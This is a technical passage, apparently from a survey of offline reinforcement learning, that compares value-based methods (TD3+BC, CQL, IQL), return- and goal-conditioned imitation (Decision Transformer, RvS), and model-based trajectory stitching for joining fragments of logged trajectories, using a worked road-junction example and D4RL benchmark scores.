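### Penalizing deviation from recorded actions

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how little one has to change an online algorithm to make it work offline. They started from TD3, which trains one network to choose actions and two to estimate values, and added a cloning term to the objective for the policy:

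maximize E[λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²], with λ = α / (average of |Q| over the log).

The division gives α = 2.5 roughly the same effect at any reward scale. The method, TD3+BC, also normalizes the state features. It did about as well as the best competitor on fifteen locomotion logs (979 points in total against 975) and trained in 39 minutes, compared with over four hours for CQL. Results changed little for α between 2 and 3, but fell on some tasks at 1, where the imitation term dominates, and at 4, where the value term dominates.

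At a junction, though, a squared-distance penalty has the same problem as a clone that outputs one average action. The turn at B can be described as a steering angle, with −1 leading to C and +1 to G. The average Q-value in the original log is 5.5, so λ is about 0.45. If the network interpolates linearly between 0 at C and 6 at G, the objective is highest at a steering angle of 0.68, which follows neither road. In the rare-turn log, the same λ puts the maximum at −0.30, on C's side of the junction. The penalty therefore harms stitching most where trajectories diverge, which is where a learner has to choose between fragments.

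Fujimoto and Gu also noticed that policies trained offline with TD3+BC, CQL and a third method occasionally had episodes that scored far below their average, even at the end of training. Average benchmark scores don't show these episodes. The same kind of policy was steady when trained online. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that unfamiliar states cause the poor episodes, but they leave the problem unsolved.

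### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Instead of constraining the policy, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the values themselves. Their method, CQL, minimizes

α E[log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Σₐ πᵦ(a|s) Q(s, a)] + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − target)²],

where the target is the usual backup. The first term pushes values down, mostly for the actions with the highest estimates, and the second pushes the recorded actions back up. At B, with C at 0, G at 6 and the river road at 8, the river road takes 88% of the downward push and G takes 12%. C and G each get an upward push of 50%. On balance the river road falls and the other two rise. The squared error then holds C and G near their true values, but the river road has no data to hold it in place, so it keeps falling until G overtakes it.

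Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value in each recorded state is at most its true value. Individual Q-values may still be too high. They also prove that, apart from sampling error, CQL amounts to maximizing the return that the log predicts, minus a penalty of

α (Σₐ π(a|s)²/πᵦ(a|s) − 1)

in each state the policy visits. This is again a measure of closeness to the behavior policy, not of support. With α = 1, the best policy under this objective always turns toward G in the original log. In the rare-turn log it does so only 4% of the time. A rare fragment costs CQL nearly as much as an unrecorded one, unless α is small.

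CQL's penalty depends on the share of vehicles that made the turn, so it is the same for one trip in a hundred as for ten thousand in a million. One trip is thin evidence, and a learner that ignored frequency would trust every fluke. But ten thousand trips are excellent evidence, and only a smaller α would reduce the penalty on them. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows the practical effect. CQL's performance declined as random behavior replaced expert behavior in two logs from simulated robots and the expert's actions became rarer.

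### Never evaluating unrecorded actions

The remaining approach never uses estimates for unrecorded actions, so it doesn't need to correct them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) starts with the backup that evaluates the behavior policy, which needs only recorded actions, and changes the kind of average that backup takes.

Their method, IQL, trains a separate network V(s) for the value of a state. An ordinary average minimizes the squared error, which treats errors in both directions alike. IQL minimizes an asymmetric version,

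E[|τ − 1(u < 0)| u²], with u = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. Errors with Q above V get weight τ and errors with Q below V get weight 1 − τ. The minimizing value is the τ-*expectile*. At B half the recorded actions are worth 6 and half are worth 0, so V solves

τ(6 − V) = (1 − τ)V,

which gives V = 6τ. With τ = 0.5 this is the plain average, 3. With τ = 0.9 it is 5.4, and "from A to B" is worth 9.4. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the best recorded action's value, so the river road's +8 never enters the calculation. To prefer B over a direct trip from A worth 8, IQL needs τ above 2/3.

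The Q-network then trains on r + γV(s′) with the ordinary squared error. Keeping the steps separate prevents IQL from overvaluing actions that happened to have lucky outcomes. For example, if the only road from B gave a reward of 0 or 6 with equal probability, an expectile over the outcomes would value it at 5.4, although no action yields more than 3 on average. IQL avoids this error by averaging over outcomes first and applying the expectile only to the choice of action.

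Finally, IQL extracts a policy by cloning the log with weights, maximizing

E[exp(κ(Q(s, a) − V(s))) log π(a|s)].

With κ = 0 this is plain cloning, and with larger κ it favors better actions. At κ = 1, the policy turns toward G 99.8% of the time with the original log and 80% with the rare-turn log.

The larger problem with IQL is that it underestimates values. In the rare-turn log, it values B at 0.5 instead of 6 when τ = 0.9, and at only 3 even when τ = 0.99. These errors also compound along a route. If a reward of 6 lies behind ten junctions in a row, and half the vehicles take a worthless exit at each one, the value at the first junction is 6τ¹⁰, or about 2.1 for τ = 0.9 and 0.006 for τ = 0.5. Kostrikov and colleagues saw this pattern in a small U-shaped maze whose log held one good trajectory and 99 random ones. Values from evaluating the behavior policy fell to nearly zero a short way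 from the goal, while IQL's values, with τ = 0.95, stayed close to the true ones.

Setting τ near 1 also risks overreacting to noise in a finite sample. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the choice as a balance between that risk and the benefit of using the best observed actions. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 for mazes and 0.7 for locomotion.

### How much stitching the methods achieve

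The AntMaze tasks in D4RL, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to a goal, come closest to the running example. In the medium and large mazes the logs contain few or no near-optimal trajectories. Kostrikov and colleagues report these normalized scores, where "one-step RL" improves once on the values of the behavior policy:

| Maze (log) | Cloning | One-step RL | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
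|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 54.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 | 74.0 | 87.5 |
| Medium (play) | 0.0 | 0.3 | 10.6 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Medium (diverse) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 53.7 | 70.0 |
| Large (play) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 15.8 | 39.6 |
| Large (diverse) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 | 47.5 |

On nine locomotion logs, which contain good complete runs, the totals for the last four methods ranged only from 677 to 699.

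One-step RL fails in the larger mazes, as the example would lead us to expect of a learner that values B at 3. The failure of TD3+BC is more surprising because it does repeat its backups, and it suggests that a penalty on the policy can undo what the values achieve. In the CQL experiments, BEAR scored 73 in the small maze, but 8 on one of the four larger-maze logs and 0 on the other three. Its support constraint permits stitching in principle, but its approximation of that constraint evidently didn't achieve it in the larger mazes. The table doesn't show whether backups are *necessary* for success there, since it includes only one method without them.

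Results on the benchmark's kitchen tasks, where a robot arm has to combine pieces of demonstrations, are weaker evidence. Kumar and colleagues reported that CQL was the only method to beat cloning, with a total of 144.6 over three logs against cloning's 115.1. Kostrikov and colleagues later reported 154.5 for a better-trained clone on the same logs, ahead of CQL and just behind IQL's 159.8.

Methods that use only recorded actions also miss routes that a little generalization would find. *A Policy-Guided Imitation Approach for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a grid whose log held two roundabout routes and some random moves. A learner that picked the best recorded action in each square reached the goal in 11 steps, while one that could take any action leading to a recorded square needed 7 or 8. The paper's method, POR, trains one policy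 to pick a promising next state and another to find the action that leads there. It can therefore make a diagonal move in a square where no trajectory did, if it has seen that move elsewhere. However, the second policy may be wrong about where an action leads. POR also applies the expectile directly to recorded outcomes, so in a random environment it can mistake a lucky outcome for a good action, an error that IQL's second network was meant to prevent.

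### Shortening the chain of backups

Even when the log covers everything, small errors add up over thousands of steps because each backup copies an estimate from the next state, along with any error in it. Recent work has focused on this weakness.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, looked for this effect by removing other obstacles. They generated up to a billion transitions per task, a thousand times the usual amount, gave the learners exact state information instead of images, and dropped goals that might require extrapolation. The tasks included guiding a humanoid robot through a giant maze and rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm. Four standard methods, including IQL and a close relative of TD3+BC, often stopped improving far below a 100% success rate, and none had any success on the eight-cube task. Networks up to 35 times larger helped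 on some tasks but didn't solve the problem.

To isolate the cause, Park and colleagues built a "combination lock", a chain of states in which one action moves forward and the other returns to the start. They compared ordinary one-step Q-learning with a version that backs up 64 steps at once. As the chain grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step version's performance fell faster. At the longest length, value has to pass through 4,096 backups in the one-step version, compared with 64 in the 64-step version.

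Such an n-step backup adds up n recorded rewards before consulting an estimate:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ E[Q(sₜ₊ₙ, aₜ₊ₙ)].

Using n-step backups improved results considerably on the large robot tasks, but it can also prevent the learner from joining two trajectories. With n = 2, the backup for "from A to B" adds the rewards of a recorded trip, 4 and 0, and stops at C. This gives a value of 4, which is lower than the 7 from evaluating the behavior policy. The learner can switch trajectories only at the end of each n-step stretch, and here it has to switch in the middle. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, also shortens the sequence of decisions the policy has to make. It scaled best overall, although it combines cloning with values of the behavior policy and doesn't repeatedly maximize. So on very long tasks, reducing accumulated errors can help more than improving the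 backup rule.

Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026) tried to keep both advantages in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*. They open with a four-by-four grid and two flawed trajectories, where the best route combines pieces of each. A three-step backup gives a negative value to a square on the best route because the recorded trajectory through it hits a penalty two moves later. Treating three actions as a single "chunk" also fails, because neither trajectory contains the combination the route needs.

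Their method, VAST, chooses the length of each backup. It first learns G(s, s⁺, k), the expected reward collected on the way from s to s⁺ in exactly k steps, and then backs up

V(s) ← max over k and sₖ of [G(s, sₖ, k) + γᵏ V(sₖ)].

From A, a recorded two-step stretch to C gives a value of 4, while one step to B gives 4 + 6 = 10, so the maximum selects the shorter backup and keeps the join. On a long stretch without useful crossings, it can select a longer backup and accumulate less error. Across 50 simulated tasks, Zheng and colleagues found that VAST matched or outperformed fixed-length methods, with the largest gains on long and complex tasks. However, the maximum is taken over states that vehicles reached rather than actions they chose. If chance determines where an action leads, the rule can credit the policy with the luckiest outcome, as POR's can.

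A simpler approach keeps the one-step backup and uses longer recorded stretches only as a check. The best possible return after an action is at least the average, over recorded continuations, of the reward earned in n steps plus the best return from the state reached. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) penalizes only Q-values that violate inequalities of this kind. In the example, the recorded trip from A implies only that "from A to B" is worth at least 4. The stitched value of 10 satisfies this bound and is kept, whereas a two-step backup would have replaced it. The method outperformed both one-step and n-step learning with about the same amount of computation. However, it was tested on online learning and on offline training followed by online practice, where a learner can still discover by acting that a route doesn't work.

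## Imitation conditioned on returns or goals

Value backups can find the route from A through B to G, but they can also spread errors, and the methods that prevent this need careful tuning. Conditioned imitation is meant to improve on the logged behavior without estimating values. It is behavioral cloning with one extra input that describes what happened after the recorded action, either the return that followed or a place the agent later reached. After training, the user requests a high return or names a goal, and the network predicts the action that led to such outcomes in the log. Poor trajectories remain useful because a trip with a return of 4 still shows the network which actions lead to that return.

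### Requesting a return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, used a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and wrote each trajectory as a sequence:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here R̂ₜ is the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from step t to the end. The trip A, B, C becomes "4, A, drive to B, 0, B, drive to C". The network takes the last few dozen steps as input and learns to predict each action from what came before it.

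To use the trained network, the user supplies a target return and the starting state. After each action, the program subtracts the reward from the target. A vehicle at D with a target of 6 drives to B and receives no reward, so the target at B is still 6. In the log, every vehicle with a return-to-go of 6 at B turns to G.

Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for plain behavior cloning. But the CQL scores came from an older version of the datasets. CQL averaged 80.6 when Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) retrained it on the newer version in *RvS*. Chen and colleagues also compared Decision Transformer with cloning only the best trajectories, and the scores were mostly close. They concluded that Decision Transformer can learn from a whole dataset and then imitate a chosen part of it.

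In one of their illustrations, a model trained on random walks through a small graph, with a reward of −1 for every step before the goal, produced shortest paths without any expert demonstrations. Here, however, the model picked the highest return it predicted was possible at every node, instead of starting with one target and lowering it. This change makes it possible to join some trajectories, as a later fix shows.

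Emmons and colleagues found that the transformer wasn't essential. Their method, also called RvS, uses an ordinary network with two hidden layers that takes only the current state and an outcome ω as input. Training maximizes the sum of log π(aₜ|sₜ, ω) over the recorded data. In one version, ω is the average reward over the rest of the trajectory. In the other, it is a goal, which during training is a randomly chosen later state from the same trajectory. The drive from A to B on the way to C therefore demonstrates how to reach both B and C. The goal version must be given the place that earns the reward, whereas value-based methods need only the recorded rewards.

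### What the request changes

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, return conditioning learns P(a|s, g), the share of visits to s followed by return g in which the agent took action a. The definition of conditional probability gives

π(a|s, g) = P(a, g|s) / P(g|s) = πᵦ(a|s) · P(g|s, a) / P(g|s).

The first factor is the behavior policy. The second is how much more likely the requested return was after action a than after an average visit to s. Brandfonbrener describes the result as the behavior policy reweighted by future returns.

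This fails in a modified example with an exit at A that gives a reward of 5 and ends the trip. Of the 50 vehicles that start at A, 40 now take the exit and 10 drive through B to C. The 50 trips from D are unchanged.

| State | Action | Times recorded | Return-to-go in the log | Value after backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | take the exit | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| A | drive to B | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| D | drive to B | 50 | 6 | 6 |
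| B | drive to C | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | drive to G | 50 | 6 | 6 |

If the user requests 5 at A, the exit gets probability 0.8 × 1/0.8 = 1. If the user requests 4, the vehicle drives to B, where the target falls to 0 and it continues to C. Requesting 10 gives 0/0, because no trip from A returned 10. A real network would still output some action, but the log doesn't determine which one.

P(g|s, a) describes the returns the recorded agents got after an action, so it includes the effects of their later mistakes. Nobody who drove from A to B went on to G, so in the log that drive returns only 4. A backup instead uses the value of the best action at B, which gives the 10 in the table. Even the plain clone does better than the policy conditioned on 5, with an average of 5.8. It takes the exit 80% of the time, but when it drives to B, it continues to G five times in six.

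Requesting 4 at A and then 6 at B would produce the best route. But the user would have to know that 4 is the better request at A, even though 5 is available.

Trained networks also tend to reproduce the returns in the log instead of the return the user requests. Emmons and colleagues trained RvS on a walking-robot log that mixed runs from a mediocre policy and an expert. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, a target of 110 produced about 105, and no target produced a return in between. They had to tune the target for each task, which normally requires running the policy, and an offline learner can't do that.

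### When the policy delivers the requested return

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved a guarantee for this kind of policy. Let f(s) be the return requested in state s. They make three assumptions:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the requested return occurs in the data with probability at least α.
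- **Near-determinism.** For every state and action, the reward or next state differs from a fixed outcome with probability at most ε.
- **Consistency.** The request falls by exactly the reward received, so f(s) = f(s′) + r.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a run has H steps, the policy's expected return J(π_f) then satisfies

E[f(s₁)] − J(π_f) ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

In a deterministic environment, ε is 0, and on average the policy earns at least the return the user requests. At A, a policy asked for 5 earns 5. But return coverage rules out a request for 10, so the theorem guarantees the best possible return only if the log already contains that return from every starting state. Conditioning can beat the log's average, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a higher return than the best recorded trajectory from the same start.

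Small amounts of randomness can make a return-conditioned policy perform much worse. Suppose one action always gives a return of 0.99, another gives 1 with probability 1% and otherwise 0, and the log contains both equally often. Only the second action ever returns 1, so a policy conditioned on 1 always chooses it and averages 0.01. Conditioning on 0.99 would solve this, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give a case where no target return works. For example, suppose a good action returns 1 with probability 0.9 but makes up only 10% of the log, while a bad action returns 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the other 90%, with both returning 0 otherwise. Both actions produce the same number of successes, so a policy conditioned on 1 chooses each half the time and averages 0.5 instead of 0.9, and a policy conditioned on 0 averages even less.

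Collecting more data doesn't necessarily produce a missing return. If the drivers from A never go to G, the return of 10 never appears. If every driver chose at random at B, it would appear eventually, but on a longer task this can take an impractical amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with a deterministic environment in which the agent first picks one of two branches. On the good branch, each right choice gives a reward of 1, but the behavior policy makes it only 10% of the time. On the poor branch, each right choice gives a reward of 0.5, and the policy makes it half the time. After a wrong choice, the agent receives no further reward.

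A return of 3 takes three right choices on the good branch, with probability 1/1,000, or six on the poor branch, with probability 1/64. Conditioning on a return of 3 therefore favors the poor branch. Only returns above H/2, which the poor branch can't reach, favor the good branch. Finding one takes on the order of 10^(H/2) trajectories, or ten billion for a 20-step task, whereas a backup only requires the log to cover the individual transitions.

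They found a similar problem in a simulation where a point moves around a plane. The reward was 1 for each step in the goal region and −1 for each step in a ring around it, and the training data came from random walks. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so hardly any had a positive return, and neither RvS nor Decision Transformer learned to achieve a positive return. With a reward that rose gradually toward the goal, return conditioning worked well, though not as well as IQL.

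Conditioned imitation has an advantage when data is scarce but good. On 25 human demonstrations of manipulating a pen with a simulated hand, Decision Transformer beat IQL, and TD3+BC was very unstable. With 5,000 expert trajectories, the value-based methods did better. In the theoretical comparison, conditioning has about the same guarantee as cloning only the best trajectories, but it can also learn from the rest.

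### Joins that happen by default

Return conditioning can still join trajectories if the usual behavior happens to lead to the crossing. In the original log, without the exit, every vehicle at A drives to B. A network conditioned on a return of 10 at A will probably do the same, because its training data contains no other action there. The target then falls to 6, which selects the turn to G.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with two logs from a walled version of the point environment. The first, *stitch-easy*, contains some trajectories that go up from the test start without reaching the goal, and others that start on the left and reach it. RvS did almost as well as the value-based methods. The second, *stitch-hard*, adds trajectories that go right from the test start, so going right is the most common action there. RvS then did no better than filtered cloning. Like the exit at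 A, the extra trajectories create a choice that can't be resolved from the recorded returns. TD3+BC also did poorly on this log, probably in part because its cloning penalty favored going right.

Decision Transformer failed completely even on stitch-easy because it conditions on the history as well as the current state and target. At B, RvS receives "B, with 6 still requested", which matches fifty recorded trips to G. Decision Transformer receives "A, then B, with 6 still requested", but every recorded vehicle that came from A continued to C. Including the history removes the shared state that makes the join possible, as the first section described. The history may have helped with the human pen demonstrations, where people's actions can depend on more than the current state.

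### Requesting a goal instead

Emmons and colleagues obtained much better results by conditioning on goals. Their normalized scores on the larger AntMaze logs are:

| Maze (log) | Cloning | Cloning successful runs only | CQL (published) | Decision Transformer | RvS with returns | RvS with goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (play) | 0.0 | 42.1 | 61.2 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 58.1 |
| Medium (diverse) | 0.0 | 37.2 | 53.7 | 0.6 | 7.7 | 67.3 |
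| Large (play) | 0.0 | 28.0 | 15.8 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 32.4 |
| Large (diverse) | 0.0 | 34.3 | 14.9 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 36.9 |

Researchers had designed these tasks to require stitching, so Emmons and colleagues were surprised that a method without backups could match CQL. They speculated that goals help the network generalize across space, much as backups connect experience across time. When they ran CQL themselves, however, it scored 0 on all four logs, which shows how hard CQL's results can be to reproduce.

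Zang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found some support for this when they repeated the stitch-easy and stitch-hard tests in *Enhancing Sub-Optimal Trajectory Stitching*. On stitch-hard, RvS with returns did worse than cloning the top 10% of trajectories, while RvS with goals did better. The distracting trajectories end in a different place from the useful ones, so a goal distinguishes them even when their returns don't. At A, for example, a network given G as its goal might drive to B because that road led to C, and C is near G on the map. This works only if places that are close on the map are also close by road. If G were next to the exit but reachable only through B, the same guess would send the vehicle the wrong way.

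The scores in the column for cloning successful runs suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the logs contain enough complete successes for a method to do fairly well without deliberate stitching. Cloning successful runs cannot choose among fragments according to what follows them, yet it scored between 28 and 42. However, the guide by Kumar and colleagues reports that filtered cloning does badly on these mazes.

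### State-goal pairs that never occur together

Ghugare and colleagues treat this kind of stitching as a problem of generalization. Training pairs each state with goals reached later in the same trajectory. At test time, the user may ask for a goal that appears only in other trajectories, so the state and goal are familiar but their combination is new. The researchers call success on such pairs *combinatorial generalization*, and measure it by comparing performance on pairs from the recorded trajectories with performance on pairs that a clone of the pooled log would produce. The two sets of pairs can differ because the clone switches between trajectories.

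In the five-state example mentioned earlier, one policy travels from state 1 through state 3 to state 4, and another from state 2 through state 3 to state 5. A clone starting at state 2 reaches state 4 half the time, but no training example pairs state 2 with goal 4. Supervised learning guarantees good predictions only on examples like those in its training data, so even unlimited data gives no guarantee for this pair. A backup, by contrast, can pass value from state 4 to state 3 and then to state 2.

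A further experiment by Ghugare and colleagues shows that a network can succeed or fail on such a pair by accident. They trained Decision Transformer ten times on a five-state log and tested whether it could go from state 1 to state 4. Three runs succeeded and seven failed. The successful networks had learned to go up from state 1 regardless of the goal, while the others had learned to go right whenever the goal was 4, regardless of the state. Both rules fit the log perfectly. When the researchers varied the recorded behavior so that the correct action in state 1 depended on the goal, all ten runs failed. On a seven-state log, the same change took Decision Transformer from ten successes to none.

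They also found that D4RL's mazes are an unreliable test of stitching. Most of the start-goal pairs used for testing already occur together in the logs. The recorded direction of travel also happens to depend largely on location, so a network can often ignore the goal. This probably explains much of RvS's success there.

Ghugare and colleagues therefore collected new logs from the same mazes. Each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, with only a small overlap between regions, and traveled between random starts and goals. Tests then asked for routes from one region to another. Both RvS and Decision Transformer struggled. For Decision Transformer in the simpler point mazes, ten times as much data hardly helped, and neither did adding layers. (Later work on network size complicates this.)

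### Borrowing goals from other trajectories

If the missing pairs are the problem, one can add them to the training data. Ghugare and colleagues proposed *temporal data augmentation*, which works as follows:

1. Take a training example (s, a, g), where action a in state s led to goal g.
2. Find a recorded state w close to g, possibly in another trajectory.
3. Pick a state g̃ that came after w in its trajectory.
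4. Train the network to take action a in state s when the goal is g̃.

From the example "at A, drive to B to reach B", the procedure can find a trip from D that also passed through B, follow it to G, and create the new example "at A, drive to B to reach G". The exit no longer causes trouble, because no trip that took it provides an example with G as the goal. The procedure only changes goal labels, unlike methods that generate connecting segments, which invent states or actions.

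Ghugare and colleagues sorted the states into 20 to 80 clusters by distance and swapped the goal in half of the training examples. This improved RvS on five of six maze tasks. With camera images as input, it improved RvS on all four tasks and Decision Transformer on three. One of these image tasks was conditioned on returns instead of goals. Each policy in the recorded data collected one of two keys for a reward of 1, and the learned policy was conditioned on a return of 2 at test time. The largest improvement across their experiments was a factor of about 2.5.

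The swap works only if nearby states are equally easy to reach. If a wall separates two neighboring states, the swap will create a false example, just as a value network may wrongly connect two sides of a junction. Ghugare and colleagues prove that, under a smoothness assumption, a single swap approximates switching trajectories once. A route pieced together from three trajectories may need two swaps. The new example shows only that an action can lead toward the goal, and there may be a quicker way.

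### Adding value estimates

Other fixes keep the conditioned policy but change the target it receives. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls trajectory stitching "the central limitation" of Decision Transformer and discusses two early responses. QDT first learns Q-values, then uses them to relabel the recorded returns. The drive from A to B would then have a return of 10 instead of 4, and requesting 10 would work. Elastic Decision Transformer shortens the history when the past is unhelpful, so at B it could ignore that the vehicle came from A.

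Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, studied a simpler method, R²CSL, which learns the best return recorded from each state and uses it as the target at every step, much like the model in the random-walk illustration. This removes the need for the consistency assumption. In the original log, the target is 4 at A and 6 at B, and the method earns 10. It also removes the need to choose a target by hand, which matters because a higher target can lead to worse results. On one log from a running robot, RvS scored 43.1 with a target of 70% of the reference range of returns and 25.5 with a target of 110%.

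Learning the best recorded return is harder when few trajectories achieve it. IQL's expectile can estimate it, but can also produce a return that isn't in the data, such as the 5.4 calculated for B earlier. A high quantile picks a return that did occur. In a simulated maze where 10% of the trajectories reached the goal, the method joined fragments with its quantile or expectile parameter at 0.95 but not at 0.85. When only 1% reached it, 0.99 worked and 0.90 didn't.

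The exit at A still defeats this method, because the best return recorded there is 5. Liu and colleagues therefore propose relabeling the returns in repeated passes through the log:

gₕ ← max(rₕ + f*(sₕ₊₁), rₕ + gₕ₊₁),

where gₕ is the return-to-go at step h and f* is the best return found for a state in the previous pass. For the drive from A to B, the first pass gives max(4 + 6, 4 + 0) = 10. The policy then requests 10 at A and 6 at B. In a deterministic environment with H steps, H − 1 passes are enough to recover the best policy that uses recorded actions. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from dynamic programming because each pass uses returns already found instead of assuming that the next state's optimal value is known. Still, the calculation is very close to a value backup, and it succeeds for the same reason.

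Their benchmark experiments used R²CSL without these repeated passes. *QHyer* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the return with an estimate of how likely an action is to lead to the goal. If a maze gives a reward only for reaching the goal, every step of a failed run has a return-to-go of 0, even if the run came close. In one medium maze, returns distinguished good steps from bad ones for only 25% of state-action pairs, compared with 92% for QHyer's estimates. At each step, QHyer predicts the highest estimate available and then the action that goes with it.

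The scores below are for the medium AntMaze with the diverse log. The first four come from Liu and colleagues, and the rest come from Lei and colleagues. Lei and colleagues took all but their own from earlier papers. Ranges cover two ways of estimating the best return.

| Method | What the policy receives as a target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | Requested return | 0 |
| Decision Transformer with R²CSL | Best recorded return from the state | 2.4–3.4 |
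| The same, trained with Q-values | Best recorded return from the state | 48.4–50.2 |
| QT | Return with the highest Q-value | 59.3 |
| RvS | Goal location | 67.3 |
| IQL | None | 70.0 |
| DMamba | Requested return | 83.2 |
| QHyer | Estimated chance of reaching the goal | 94.0 |

The comparison between the second and third rows is the most informative. Adding Q-values raises the score from about 3 to about 50, so the best recorded return alone wasn't enough there. QHyer's advantage over IQL is smaller in the large mazes, where QHyer scores 44.2 to IQL's 39.6 with the play log and 57.5 to 47.5 with the diverse log.

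DMamba, a Decision Transformer with a different kind of sequence network, beat IQL in the medium maze even though it uses no value estimates. A high score may reflect better imitation of recorded routes, since most of D4RL's test pairs already occur in the logs.

The same applies to QHyer, whose estimates come from what happened later in recorded trajectories, not from repeated backups. In the extended example, nobody who drove from A to B later reached G, so an exact estimate from the log would give that drive no chance of reaching G. QHyer could find the route only if its network generalized from other places. Even so, removing the estimates in an ablation left the model doing little more than behavioral cloning, and more accurate estimates gave better policies.

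SC-RvS, by Zang and colleagues, combines goals with values learned through backups. It uses these values to favor promising actions, and trains a second network to propose a goal in each state, so the user doesn't have to name one. By contrast, *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports stitching without value backups or step-by-step rewards. Before a run starts, the model infers a summary of a whole trajectory from the desired return, then uses it as a plan throughout the run. The evidence includes D4RL mazes, so the same doubt applies about what the test pairs measure.

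Randomness remains a problem for these repairs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind can be arbitrarily far from the best policy in a random environment, and Lei and colleagues prove their guarantee only for deterministic transitions. Requesting the best recorded return in every state can even make the policy worse. In the earlier gamble, that return is 1, so the policy would give up a guaranteed 0.99 to pursue it.

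## Adding artificial connections between trajectories

Temporal data augmentation only relabels goals. Other methods add new transitions to the dataset, or to a graph built from it, before a policy is trained or run. They suit datasets in which good fragments come close to each other but never share a state. A value network may join such fragments without anyone noticing, whereas an added transition is a specific prediction that a program can test before any policy learns from it. For example, the prediction might be that a certain steering command takes a vehicle from one point to another. But the test usually relies on models trained on the same dataset, so it can be wrong where data is sparse.

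### One algorithm step by step

Model-based Trajectory Stitching keeps all the recorded states, invents only actions and rewards, and ends with ordinary cloning. Hepburn and Montana (2022), in *Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications*, start by rewriting the probability of a single step:

π(a|s) · p(s′|s, a) = p(s′|s) · p(a|s, s′).

On the left, the agent picks an action and the environment produces the next state, while on the right, the next state comes first, followed by the action that would produce it. The algorithm can therefore look for a better next state and then find an action that leads to it.

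Suppose again that vehicles cross the junction at slightly different points. Those from A arrive at 0 meters on average, give or take a meter, but one of them arrived at 2 meters and continued to C. A vehicle from D passed through at 1 meter on its way to G. The algorithm processes the trip from A as follows:

1. It collects recorded states that could replace the vehicle's next state. To save time, Hepburn and Montana (2022), in *Model-based Trajectory Stitching for Improved Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider only states near the recorded next state and states that followed from somewhere near the current one. The point at 1 meter is such a candidate.
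2. It tests whether the candidate is reachable. Several neural networks, trained from different random starting points, each predict the next state as a Gaussian distribution pᵢ(s′|s). A candidate ŝ passes only if minᵢ pᵢ(ŝ|s) > maxᵢ pᵢ(s′|s), which means that even its lowest density must exceed the highest density of the recorded next state. If two networks predict averages of −0.2 and 0.2 meters, with a standard deviation of 1, the density is at least 0.19 at 1 meter and at most 0.08 at 2 meters, so the candidate passes.
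3. It compares values. A further network V estimates what each state is worth under the behavior policy. The algorithm takes the reachable candidate with the highest value, as long as that exceeds the value of the recorded next state. Here the values are 6 and 0.
4. It generates an action that plausibly leads from s to ŝ, and then a reward for that step, which should be close to 4.
5. It continues from the new state along the other trajectory, looking for further joins on the way. The finished trajectory replaces the original only if its return is higher by a set margin. With a margin of 10%, a return of 10 easily beats the required 4.4.

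After each pass through the dataset, the algorithm retrains V on the new trajectories and repeats the process. Without retraining, it would miss the value of joins later in a trajectory, as one-step RL does. Hepburn and Montana run five passes, then train a policy on the resulting trajectories by behavioural cloning.

The reachability test checks whether a next state is common, which isn't quite the same as whether the agent can get there. A vehicle from A that arrived at 0.5 meters would not get the join above, because its own arrival point is already more typical than the one at 1 meter. In the rare-turn log, with an exact crossing at B, the drive to G could never replace the drive to C because it is 99 times less frequent. The original log would also stay unchanged, because G and C are equally frequent there and the value comparison leaves out the reward for the step itself. Trips end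 at both G and C, so both have a value of 0.

The steps also don't test the generated action. They establish that states like ŝ tend to follow states like s, but if the outcome depended on luck, no action can reliably reproduce it. Mistakes are harmful because the new trajectory replaces the old one, which removes the record of what really happened from the clone's training data.

Stitching raised the clone's score on eleven of twelve D4RL locomotion logs and lowered it by 0.1% on the other. The gains were largest on mixed data. For example, the hopping robot's score rose from 62.3 to 94.8 on a log that combined data from a mediocre policy and an expert. On logs taken from a learner's training history, the average rose from 34.3 to 50.5, still well below IQL's 70.9.

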